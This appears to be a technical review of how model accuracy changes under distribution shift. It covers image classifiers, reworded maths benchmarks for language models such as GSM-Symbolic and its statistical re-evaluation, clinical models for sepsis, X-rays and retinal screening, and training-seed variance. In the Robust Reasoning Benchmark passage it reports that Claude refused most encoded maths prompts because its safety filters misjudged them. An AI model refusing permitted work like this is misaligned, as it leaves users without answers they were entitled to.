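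In tests of more than 40 classifiers, the ranking depended on both the kind of change and its strength. For example, the best model in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow. This is compatible with the stable ranking on ImageNetV2, which involves one mild shift, but it limits how far that result can be generalised. Models first trained on unlabelled images held up better than models trained on a larger labelled set.

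The image generator sometimes produces a picture that no longer shows the intended object. The automatic filter caught 88% of these in a sample that people had checked, but it also removed 12% of the good images. Even before snow was added, a standard network recognised only 74% of the generated objects. Small differences between models on such a test could therefore reflect how the generator draws objects as much as the effect of the weather.

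### Comparing models and finding causes

Nearly all of these comparisons use existing models built for other purposes, which differ in many ways at once. Of the two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points of effective robustness and the other gained none. The second result shows that the data alone can't explain the first network's gain, but the networks also had different architectures and training methods, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

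Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of dataset size by training models on half of ImageNet, a quarter of it, and so on down to one thirty-second. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Only the amount of data varied in this controlled experiment, but all the datasets were smaller than ImageNet, while the earlier gains had appeared in models trained on much larger and more varied datasets. The variety of the images may matter more than their number, or more data may help only above a certain size.

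They also found that a model's performance on brightened or blurred images was among the better predictors of its performance on re-collected sets. However, models trained on brightened and blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on the re-collected sets.

Most points in these plots come from a single training run, and another random seed would have moved them. When two published models differ by one or two percentage points under shift, the cause may be the data, the architecture, the settings or the seed. To find out which, researchers have to retrain the same model several times, changing only one of these factors.

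## Reworded and renumbered benchmarks for language models

To test image models on slightly different data, researchers had to find new photographs, and they could not be sure how much harder the new ones were. Language models answer questions written as text, so researchers can produce new questions by rule. They take an old question, change the names, numbers, wording or layout, and work out the new answer. In principle, they know exactly how the new question differs from the old one.

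### Changing a question but keeping the method

Here is an invented problem of the kind that appears in school mathematics tests:

> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?

The answer is 4 × 6 − 9 = 15. A researcher can turn this into a template by replacing the names and objects with slots for words and the numbers with a, b and c. The answer becomes a × b − c, on the condition that c is no larger than a × b. A computer can then fill in the slots. One variant might change only the words:

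> Tomás buys 4 trays of eggs with 6 eggs in each. He gives 9 eggs to his neighbour. How many eggs does he have left?

Another might change only the numbers:

> Maya buys 17 boxes of pencils with 28 pencils in each. She gives 139 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?

All three problems need one multiplication, then one subtraction. But the answer to the last is 337, and a pupil who understands the problem may still miscalculate 17 × 28. Researchers can also keep the problem the same but add typing errors or extra spaces, or change the layout of the prompt (the full text the model receives).

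If a model solves the original question but fails the variants, it may have been trained on the original. Language models train on vast amounts of internet text, which can include published test questions and their answers. With this contamination, a test score is no longer guaranteed to reflect performance on new questions and can be too high.

### GSM-Symbolic and its conclusion about reasoning

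GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, 1,319 of which form the test set. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 100 of the test questions and generated 50 variants of each, making 50 new test sets that each contain one version of all 100 problems. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's strongest at the time, and began each prompt with eight worked examples. Wherever the software allowed, they removed deliberate randomness from the answers by taking the most probable continuation at each step.

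Most models did worse on the variants. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 85% on the original questions and 80.7% on average on the variants, and one version of Mistral 7B fell from 42% to 30.5%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the middle of the range of variant scores. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

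Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, but they also proposed a broader hypothesis about large language models (LLMs). They hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. They argued that someone who understands the pencil problem should still be able to solve it when the numbers change.

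### Why 5,000 answers carry less information than they seem to

For each model, the comparison involves 100 answers to original questions and 5,000 answers to variants. The 5,000 answers come from only 100 problems, however. A model that can't do the pencil problem will probably fail most of its variants, so after the first few answers, further ones add little. If n answers come in groups of m, and two answers from the same group have a correlation of ρ, they tell us about as much about overall accuracy as

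n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 50 variants per problem and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers are worth about 196.

A bigger problem is that the original score comes from only 100 answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact and tests whether the average variant score differs from it. For Phi-3-mini, the 50 variant scores had a standard deviation of 2.94 points, so the standard error of their average is 2.94/√50, or 0.42 points. The original score is more than ten standard errors from that average, which looks conclusive.

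But the original score also comes from a single set of 100 questions, and scores on single sets have a standard deviation of 2.94 points, so 85% is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If the original questions were another set from the same templates, the model would score at least 85% about 7% of the time.

Critics proposed a test that treats both scores as uncertain, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. But they argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every superficial variant of it, so any variation in results within a template counts against the model. They are therefore testing whether the model is consistent, while the critics are testing whether its average accuracy fell.

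### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model, a standard tool for grouped data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁V + u_t.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The analysis assumes that u_t, which describes how easy template t is for the language model, is normally distributed across templates. Because u_t accounts for differences in difficulty between problems, b₁ measures how much the odds of a correct answer change when the same problem appears in a new version.

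Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in b₁ by drawing 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitting the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model. They drew each template with all its variants because answers to variants of the same template are related and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

In the reported figures, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for eight models. Twenty tests at that level should produce about one false alarm even if nothing changed. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60% to 39.7%.

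The other models may also have been affected, because a test with only 100 original questions often can't detect a drop of about 7 points. Meta's Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points and is among the eight, while a version of it trained to follow instructions lost 7.1 points and is not.

More variants would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only one original question per template. Assuming that originals and variants are equally variable, the spread in Phi-3-mini's scores implies a standard error of about 3 points for the drop. Detecting a true drop of 3 points 80% of the time would take about 770 templates, which the GSM8K test set is large enough to supply.

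The 20 models' results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would decline. The 19 declines therefore suggest a shared cause without identifying it, and they are weaker evidence against chance than 19 matching results in 20 coin tosses would be.

The new scores also differ from the published ones by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the variants. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the model files had changed, and mention slightly different prompts as another possibility. The published table may also contain copying errors, because in five pairs of models the basic and instruction-trained versions have exactly the same average and spread on the variants. Both the largest drop in the table (24.4 points, for Gemma 7B) and the largest gain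 (13.6 points, for Llama 3 8B) involve these repeated figures. In the retest, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6.

### The variants contain larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in the variants close to the originals, but they needed somewhat wider ranges to generate enough variants. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the variants tended to be larger. The share of numbers below a given cut-off differed between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points, depending on the cut-off.

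They then measured how demanding the numbers in each question were by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

γ is about 2.3 (0.60 + 0.78 + 0.95) for the original pencil problem and about 4.8 for the variant with 17, 28 and 139. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to their equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

They also asked the eight models to write a short program for each question, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared. It scored 63% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants with one form of this prompt, and 66% and 63.8% with another. This suggests that phi-2 usually found the right method for the new problems but made arithmetic mistakes. However, the new prompt also changed the format, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic.

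Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to matter much. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for GSM-Symbolic. But small differences add up over several steps. If a problem takes four equations and one error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right is 0.989⁴, or 95.7%, for GSM8K and 0.983⁴, or 93.4%, for GSM-Symbolic. That difference of about 2 points would be a substantial part of a 5-point drop.

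### What remains of the 2024 claim

Scores probably did drop, since nearly all the models moved in the same direction, but for most models the drop was modest and its size is uncertain. Larger numbers in the renumbered problems explain some of it. Neither finding shows that the models can't reason, because a model could choose the right method every time and still lose points through multiplication errors.

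The inconsistency within templates is better established. The models often solved some variants of a problem and failed others, even when only the names had changed, and the re-evaluation does not contradict this. Whether this counts strongly against the models depends on how consistent people are. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect people's results to vary very little on such simple problems, but they did not test anyone.

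They also created a harder set of questions by adding a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. One question about buying school supplies gives the current prices and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview applied the 10% anyway. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the original questions to 77.4% on these, and GPT-4o's fell from 95% to 63.1%. Sampling noise can't explain GPT-4o's 32-point drop, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this part of the study. But irrelevant details can mislead people too, so without human results it is unclear whether adding one is a small shift.

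When Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems longer by adding two genuine conditions, most models did much worse, but o1-preview scored 94%, compared with 92.7% on the ordinary variants. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models in 2024 broke down as problems became more complex.

### Changing the text but leaving the numbers alone

Leaving the numbers unchanged is one way to avoid the arithmetic problem. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 rules to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Some rules are mild, such as inserting "not not" before certain words. Others reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems word by word, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. Where a rule needed explaining, the prompt included instructions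 for recovering the original text.

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B (open-weight) | 53% |

Accuracy varied widely between the rules behind these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B solved 16% and about 1%, respectively.

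Claude refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to hide forbidden instructions. Its score is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability, although the refusals would still have left users without an answer.

Most of these changes aren't small shifts, because a person would need pencil and paper to undo them. A model that fails may have got the decoding wrong rather than the mathematics. The decoding also counted toward a limit on how much text the models could produce, and Golikov and colleagues marked any answer that hit the limit as wrong.

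Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding step by putting several unaltered problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models did worse than when given a single problem. The researchers think the models' earlier working interferes with solving the current problem. If so, part of the drop in scores under the 13 rules may come from the long decoding that precedes the mathematics.

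### Typing errors, stray characters and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds typing errors, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, emotional phrases and paraphrases to eight public benchmarks. These changes are closer to what users actually type. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the altered questions examined still contained all the information needed to answer them.

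On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Open-weight models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. The effect of stray characters around the prompt varied much more between models, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 21.6 points and GPT-5 only 0.8. These figures use the worst change of each type, so they partly reflect chance. GPT-5 also ran with very little of its usual reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss under three of the word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

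A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though many of the reorderings were minor. With extra spaces around punctuation and split words, the average correlation between old and new rankings was about 0.9. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. With stray quotation marks or line breaks, the average correlation fell to around 0.65 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

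Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let p_i be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. If we score each answer as 1 or 0, then

variance of all answers = variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in how much rewording affects them. A model might always get the same half of the questions right, however they are worded, so all the variation in its results is between questions. Another model might also score 50% by getting every question right in exactly half of its versions, in which case all the variation comes from the wording.

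The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each version only once, and some answers might have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated. A model that guesses will also switch between right and wrong answers as the wording changes. On a benchmark with very hard questions, a high share may therefore reflect guessing, rather than typing errors that made the model miss questions it could otherwise answer.

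### The same problems in 15 languages

Translation is another small shift, at least for someone fluent in both languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated the 100 templates into other languages and adapted names, currencies and units. They generated 20 variants per template in each of 15 languages, 30,000 questions in all. They used a mixed-effects model with separate terms for the problem, the language and the family of language models.

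Of the language features studied, the amount of text available in a language mattered most. Models had about twice the odds of answering correctly in a language one standard deviation higher on the measure of web text. A model with 32 billion weights did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. All the models were open-weight, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

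Their checks also showed that faulty questions were one reason for low scores. They generated 20 versions of each problem, gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, and reviewed every template that it got wrong. One question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another. It had two defensible answers, because "more likely" could refer to a ratio or to a difference in percentage points. A template repeats such a fault in every variant, and a model that had memorised the original answer would get only the original right.

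### Which comparison separates the explanations

A model can do worse on altered questions because it had memorised the originals, because the new questions are harder, because it is sensitive to format, or because the samples are small. The average drop alone can't distinguish these explanations. Models did nearly as well when only the names changed, but this doesn't rule out memorisation. The answer stays the same, so a model that associates the numbers in the question with that answer would still get it right.

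Prompt format can also affect accuracy far more than the change under study. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, partly because it often returned no answer. With the earlier examples, it had scored 7.6 points lower on the variants than on the originals.

Each explanation calls for its own comparison:

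| Explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Published problems and newly written, unpublished ones, each with variants |
| Harder variants | Variants with numbers of the same size as the originals, also given to people |
| Format sensitivity | Originals and variants, each in several formats |
| Sampling noise | Many templates, with repeated answers to each question |

A single study could combine all four. Researchers would write several hundred new problems in the style of GSM8K and keep them private. They would then use the same procedure to produce variants of the published and private problems. Since no model can have memorised the private originals, any drop in accuracy on their variants must have another cause. If accuracy fell by 6 points on the published problems and 4 on the private ones, the 2-point difference would estimate the effect of memorisation. This assumes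 that the two sets are otherwise alike, and with several hundred problems in each, a 2-point difference would be hard to tell from noise.

All five studies started from published questions, so none could make that comparison. Changing the numbers is also becoming a weaker safeguard against memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and 5,000 variants, and newer models may have trained on them. The code that Enevoldsen and colleagues released can generate millions of new variants, but a model trained on the same 100 templates may do well on those too, even if it would do poorly on a problem from a new template.

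## Reports from systems in use

A hospital that installs a model may have different patients, machines and working habits from those behind the training data. Nobody chose these differences, unlike the changes researchers make when they rewrite a benchmark. Medicine has the best records of how models perform after such shifts, because hospitals usually learn later whether a patient had the disease. Doctors also expect external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data.

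Medical papers often report the area under the curve (AUC) rather than accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model with a good AUC can still produce far too many false alarms if the condition is rare.

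### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported that the model also missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

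Much of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could do well by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognised the infection. The Michigan team discarded such late scores. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. This is more than a small shift because both the labels and the hospital changed, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated from the 0.63 alone.

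Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first was a logistic regression, which scores a patient by a weighted sum of the inputs. The second combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

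| Health system | AUC | Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, so this time their results agreed with the developer's figures. But hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings. For example, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

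The old version kept running silently at all four systems, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The highest AUC was slightly above Epic's original claim and the lowest was barely above the 2021 study's result, so the assessment of the model would have depended on which hospital tested it.

Wong and colleagues think the new version is better at recognising patients who arrive with sepsis than those who develop it in hospital, who are more common at large specialist centres. They can't say how much of the improvement came from the new type of model, because all four systems had also adjusted the model locally. They had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

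The scoring method can affect a model's measured performance as much as the hospital does. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC for the second version of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. This difference, on the same model and patients, is larger than the gap that discredited the first version.

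### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Neither sepsis model is a deep network. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained deep networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They worked with 158,323 stored X-rays rather than a system in use, but they could trace a cause in more detail than most field reports do. A network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and New York's Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

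The first figure is flattering. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's pictures and 1.2% of the NIH's, and a network trained to name the hospital from the picture was right more than 99.9% of the time. Since the AUC compares a sick patient with a healthy one, the mix of hospitals in those pairs matters. From the numbers of pictures, one can work out that the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH in about 73% of pairs. In 25% both come from the same hospital, and in 2% the hospitals are the other way round. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, without looking at the lungs, would score

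0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.86,

and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. The network's AUC within a single hospital was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Putting their weighted average, 0.79, in place of the 0.5 gives 0.93, almost exactly the figure for the mixed test. So the network did about as well in Indiana as it did within either hospital, and most of the apparent loss was credit for recognising the hospital. (Indiana had only 39 pictures with pneumonia, so its figure is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.)

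Performance fell more for networks trained at one hospital. The AUC of the network trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 on that hospital's images to 0.717 on NIH images, and the AUC of the network trained at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Both networks did slightly worse on images from Indiana than on images from the hospital where they were trained, but chance could explain those differences.

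Zech and colleagues then varied only the share of pneumonia at each source. When the shares were equal, the network did about equally well on X-rays from the sources it was trained on and on those from Indiana. When the shares differed tenfold, its score rose on the training sources but not on Indiana. Balancing the disease rates is therefore a plausible remedy. The problem is a structural failure, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected a similar failure in COVID-19 classifiers, which did well on X-rays from familiar sources and poorly on others. They point to differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning.

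### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and screening programmes check for this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a deep network on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national programme, all of them gradable (clear enough to assess). The network caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for human graders, and correctly cleared 96% of the others.

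In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed a system in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A 97% score measured only on readable photographs leaves out the ones the system can't read, but in a clinic somebody still has to retake those photographs or refer the patient.

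*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study that ran in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020, counted these practical problems. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatens sight. That is close to the earlier result, though the two studies measured different things. Of these patients, 31.5% needed a referral, some for disease and others because of unreadable images or poor eyesight. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard.

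*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classified 96.4% of the other patients as not severe. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy. Most of the researchers worked for Google or for the hospital using the system, but a random sample from routine use is better evidence than most field reports offer.

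Another system did worse in India after a change of camera. Its developers had used hospital photographs of dilated pupils, taken by experts with table-top cameras. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022), field workers with little training went house to house and photographed undilated pupils with handheld cameras. Among 11,199 patients, the system caught 72.1% of those with disease needing referral (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest. It also accepted about a third of the unreadable images as readable.

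Poor photographs may not be the whole explanation. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) describes a network trained on handheld pictures from 20 Indian sites. It detected 93.9% of cases and correctly cleared 96.0% of the rest, so at least those pictures contained the information needed. However, its developers trained and tested it within one collection, so these figures indicate its accuracy only on similar data.

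### The same model and a rarer outcome

A model's performance can also decline without the model being moved to another hospital. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a logistic regression to estimate each veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated its scores for 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, whom several offices treat as high-risk, the share who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. There was no significant decline before the pandemic.

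Most of this needs no fault in the ranking. If an office always flags a fixed share of patients, then

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × frequency of the outcome / share flagged.

In 2016 the sensitivity was 48.4% and the outcome occurred in 3.76% of veterans, so with a tenth of veterans flagged, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 18.2%. By 2020 the outcome's frequency had fallen to 2.97%, and with the same sensitivity the formula gives 14.4%, almost exactly the observed value. This is label shift, as in the flu example, and it explains why the AUC stayed stable. Kolla and colleagues also found that inputs such as telehealth visits had changed, but removing those inputs and refitting the model didn't reduce the decline.

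Among flagged veterans who received palliative care, the share of false alarms rose from 61% to 69% between 2018 and 2020. Retraining would restore the old precision only if the new model ranked patients better than the old one ever had. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, notes that the evidence for automatic retraining comes largely from past or simulated data rather than live use.

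### How large the losses usually are

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture than individual cases can. It reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse, of which only 84 included external validation. In these 84, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of them, so in many of the others it must have fallen only slightly or even risen. The same few datasets were used repeatedly, so the results are less independent than their number suggests.

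*Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) compares internal and external results in 77 studies and finds that performance was 6% lower on external data on average. The changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and in 78% of the studies the loss was no more than 10%. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a Johns Hopkins team examined 86 algorithms and found that over 80% did worse on external data, but only 24% did substantially worse.

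Diagnostic models can perform well on average in external tests while the result at the next hospital remains almost unpredictable. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), average sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in studies with external validation, but the 95% prediction interval for a new external study ran from 0.32 to 0.99. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists brain-scan models that kept their accuracy at another hospital, and a handwriting and movement model whose accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% in a new language.

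### Which results get published

Newspapers and journals take an interest when a product used in hundreds of hospitals fails, while a hospital that confirms the vendor's figure has less to write about. The famous cases therefore probably overstate how often models fail. The WILDS benchmark has a similar bias because it leaves out shifts that did little harm. Developers have the opposite incentive and can choose not to publish a disappointing external test. Nobody knows which bias is larger, partly because so many models leave no record. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) found 56 models in clinical use, of which only 27% had undergone external validation, and judged 86% of the publications to be at high risk of bias.

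Selection can produce an apparent loss even without a shift. Suppose a team builds ten equally good models, and chance varies their test AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the results are independent, the highest will on average be too high by about 1.54 × 0.02, or 0.03. If the team publishes that model, an outside test on the same kinds of patients will tend to find a drop of about 0.03. This is close to the average loss in intensive care, though the similarity doesn't show that selection caused that loss.

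### Why the cause stays uncertain

Of the evidence in this report, only the field reports show how a drop in performance affects people's work. At the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within twelve hours, a workload that no benchmark would have shown.

These reports are much weaker evidence about causes. *Validation is not enough* (2026) describes how models in routine care come to depend on working practices, record-keeping and treatment routes that keep changing. Staff may also respond to the alerts. The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have helped create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, however, so a large effect of this kind is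 unlikely.

The difference between a developer's figure and a field figure has at least four parts:

loss = b + c_r + m + e.

Here b is the loss under the shift common to every run of the training recipe, and c_r is the extra loss specific to run r. Differences in definitions and scoring contribute m, and e is sampling error. A larger sample shrinks e, and agreeing on definitions removes m. But a report on one model gives only the sum of b and c_r, and b itself combines the effects of patients, equipment and working practices.

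For a logistic regression, c_r is practically zero, because retraining on the same data leads to the same weights. The seed therefore can't explain the first sepsis model's result or the veterans' score, but for deep networks it might explain part of a loss in performance. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026), nine deep models for detecting heart murmurs had similar AUCs, from about 0.82 to 0.90, on data from the same source as their training data. Their results on two outside datasets diverged sharply from these figures and differed between the two datasets. A hospital that had bought one of the models would have seen only that model's loss. The nine also had different architectures, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the seed. D'Amour and colleagues isolated it by retraining one retinal model and testing it on a camera type they had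 left out of training.

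## Retraining the same model with a different random seed

A hospital that buys one retinal imaging model can't tell whether repeating the same training procedure would have produced a model that worked better with its cameras. The developer can find out by training the model several times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results.

D'Amour and colleagues applied this design to models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records. They first confirmed that the runs scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data. They then gave every model the same stress tests and checked whether the ordinary scores predicted which runs would do well on them. A wide spread in scores on a stress test is a sign of underspecification, unless it is just noise.

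Noise makes it hard to compare seeds by their test scores. A seed can score higher because it produced a better model, or because it produced an equally good model that happens to get more of the examples in that particular test set right. Distinguishing between the two takes a very large number of runs.

### Lucky seeds on an ordinary test

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, ranging from 0 to 64 passes through the data. After 64 passes, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, which is more than the gap between the two leading methods on CIFAR-10 for most of the benchmark's history.

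To test whether some seeds give better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs are better, those that do well on the first half should also do well on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run was no better than average. But when models had trained for only four passes through the data, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

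Whether a run classifies one test image correctly is also nearly independent of whether it classifies another correctly. In one pair, 36.2% of runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

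This leads to a formula that separates test-set variance from underlying variance. Let n be the number of test examples and ε_i the share of runs that get example i wrong. A run's error rate is an average of n zeros and ones, so its variance has one part from single examples and one from pairs of examples. On average over test sets,

test-set variance = (1 − 1/n) · underlying variance + (1/n) · average of ε_i(1 − ε_i).

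The last term is the spread that would remain if all runs had the same true accuracy and differed only in which images they got wrong. The underlying variance equals the average covariance between errors on two separately drawn examples, which is positive when some runs are better than others overall.

After 64 passes, the last term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The underlying standard deviation is therefore about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. After four passes, the last term gives 0.22 and the observed figure is 0.56, so the underlying standard deviation is about 0.52 points. The four-pass runs differ in quality, so picking a good one would help.

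Jordan also explains why the score must vary on a finite test set, even among equally good runs. Taken together, the runs are roughly calibrated, so that if 30% of them label certain pictures "cat", about 30% of those pictures really are cats. Consider a task with two classes and a group of pictures that a share q of runs label "yes". The average error rate on these pictures is 2q(1 − q), while the variance between runs on each picture is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. When the underlying variance is negligible, this gives

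test-set variance ≈ error rate / 2n.

The error rate of a classifier that averages 5% error on 10,000 test images should therefore have a standard deviation between seeds of √(0.05/20,000), or 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it fitted the measured results with an R² of 0.996. If the training recipe is stable, a developer can estimate from a single run how much the test score would vary between seeds.

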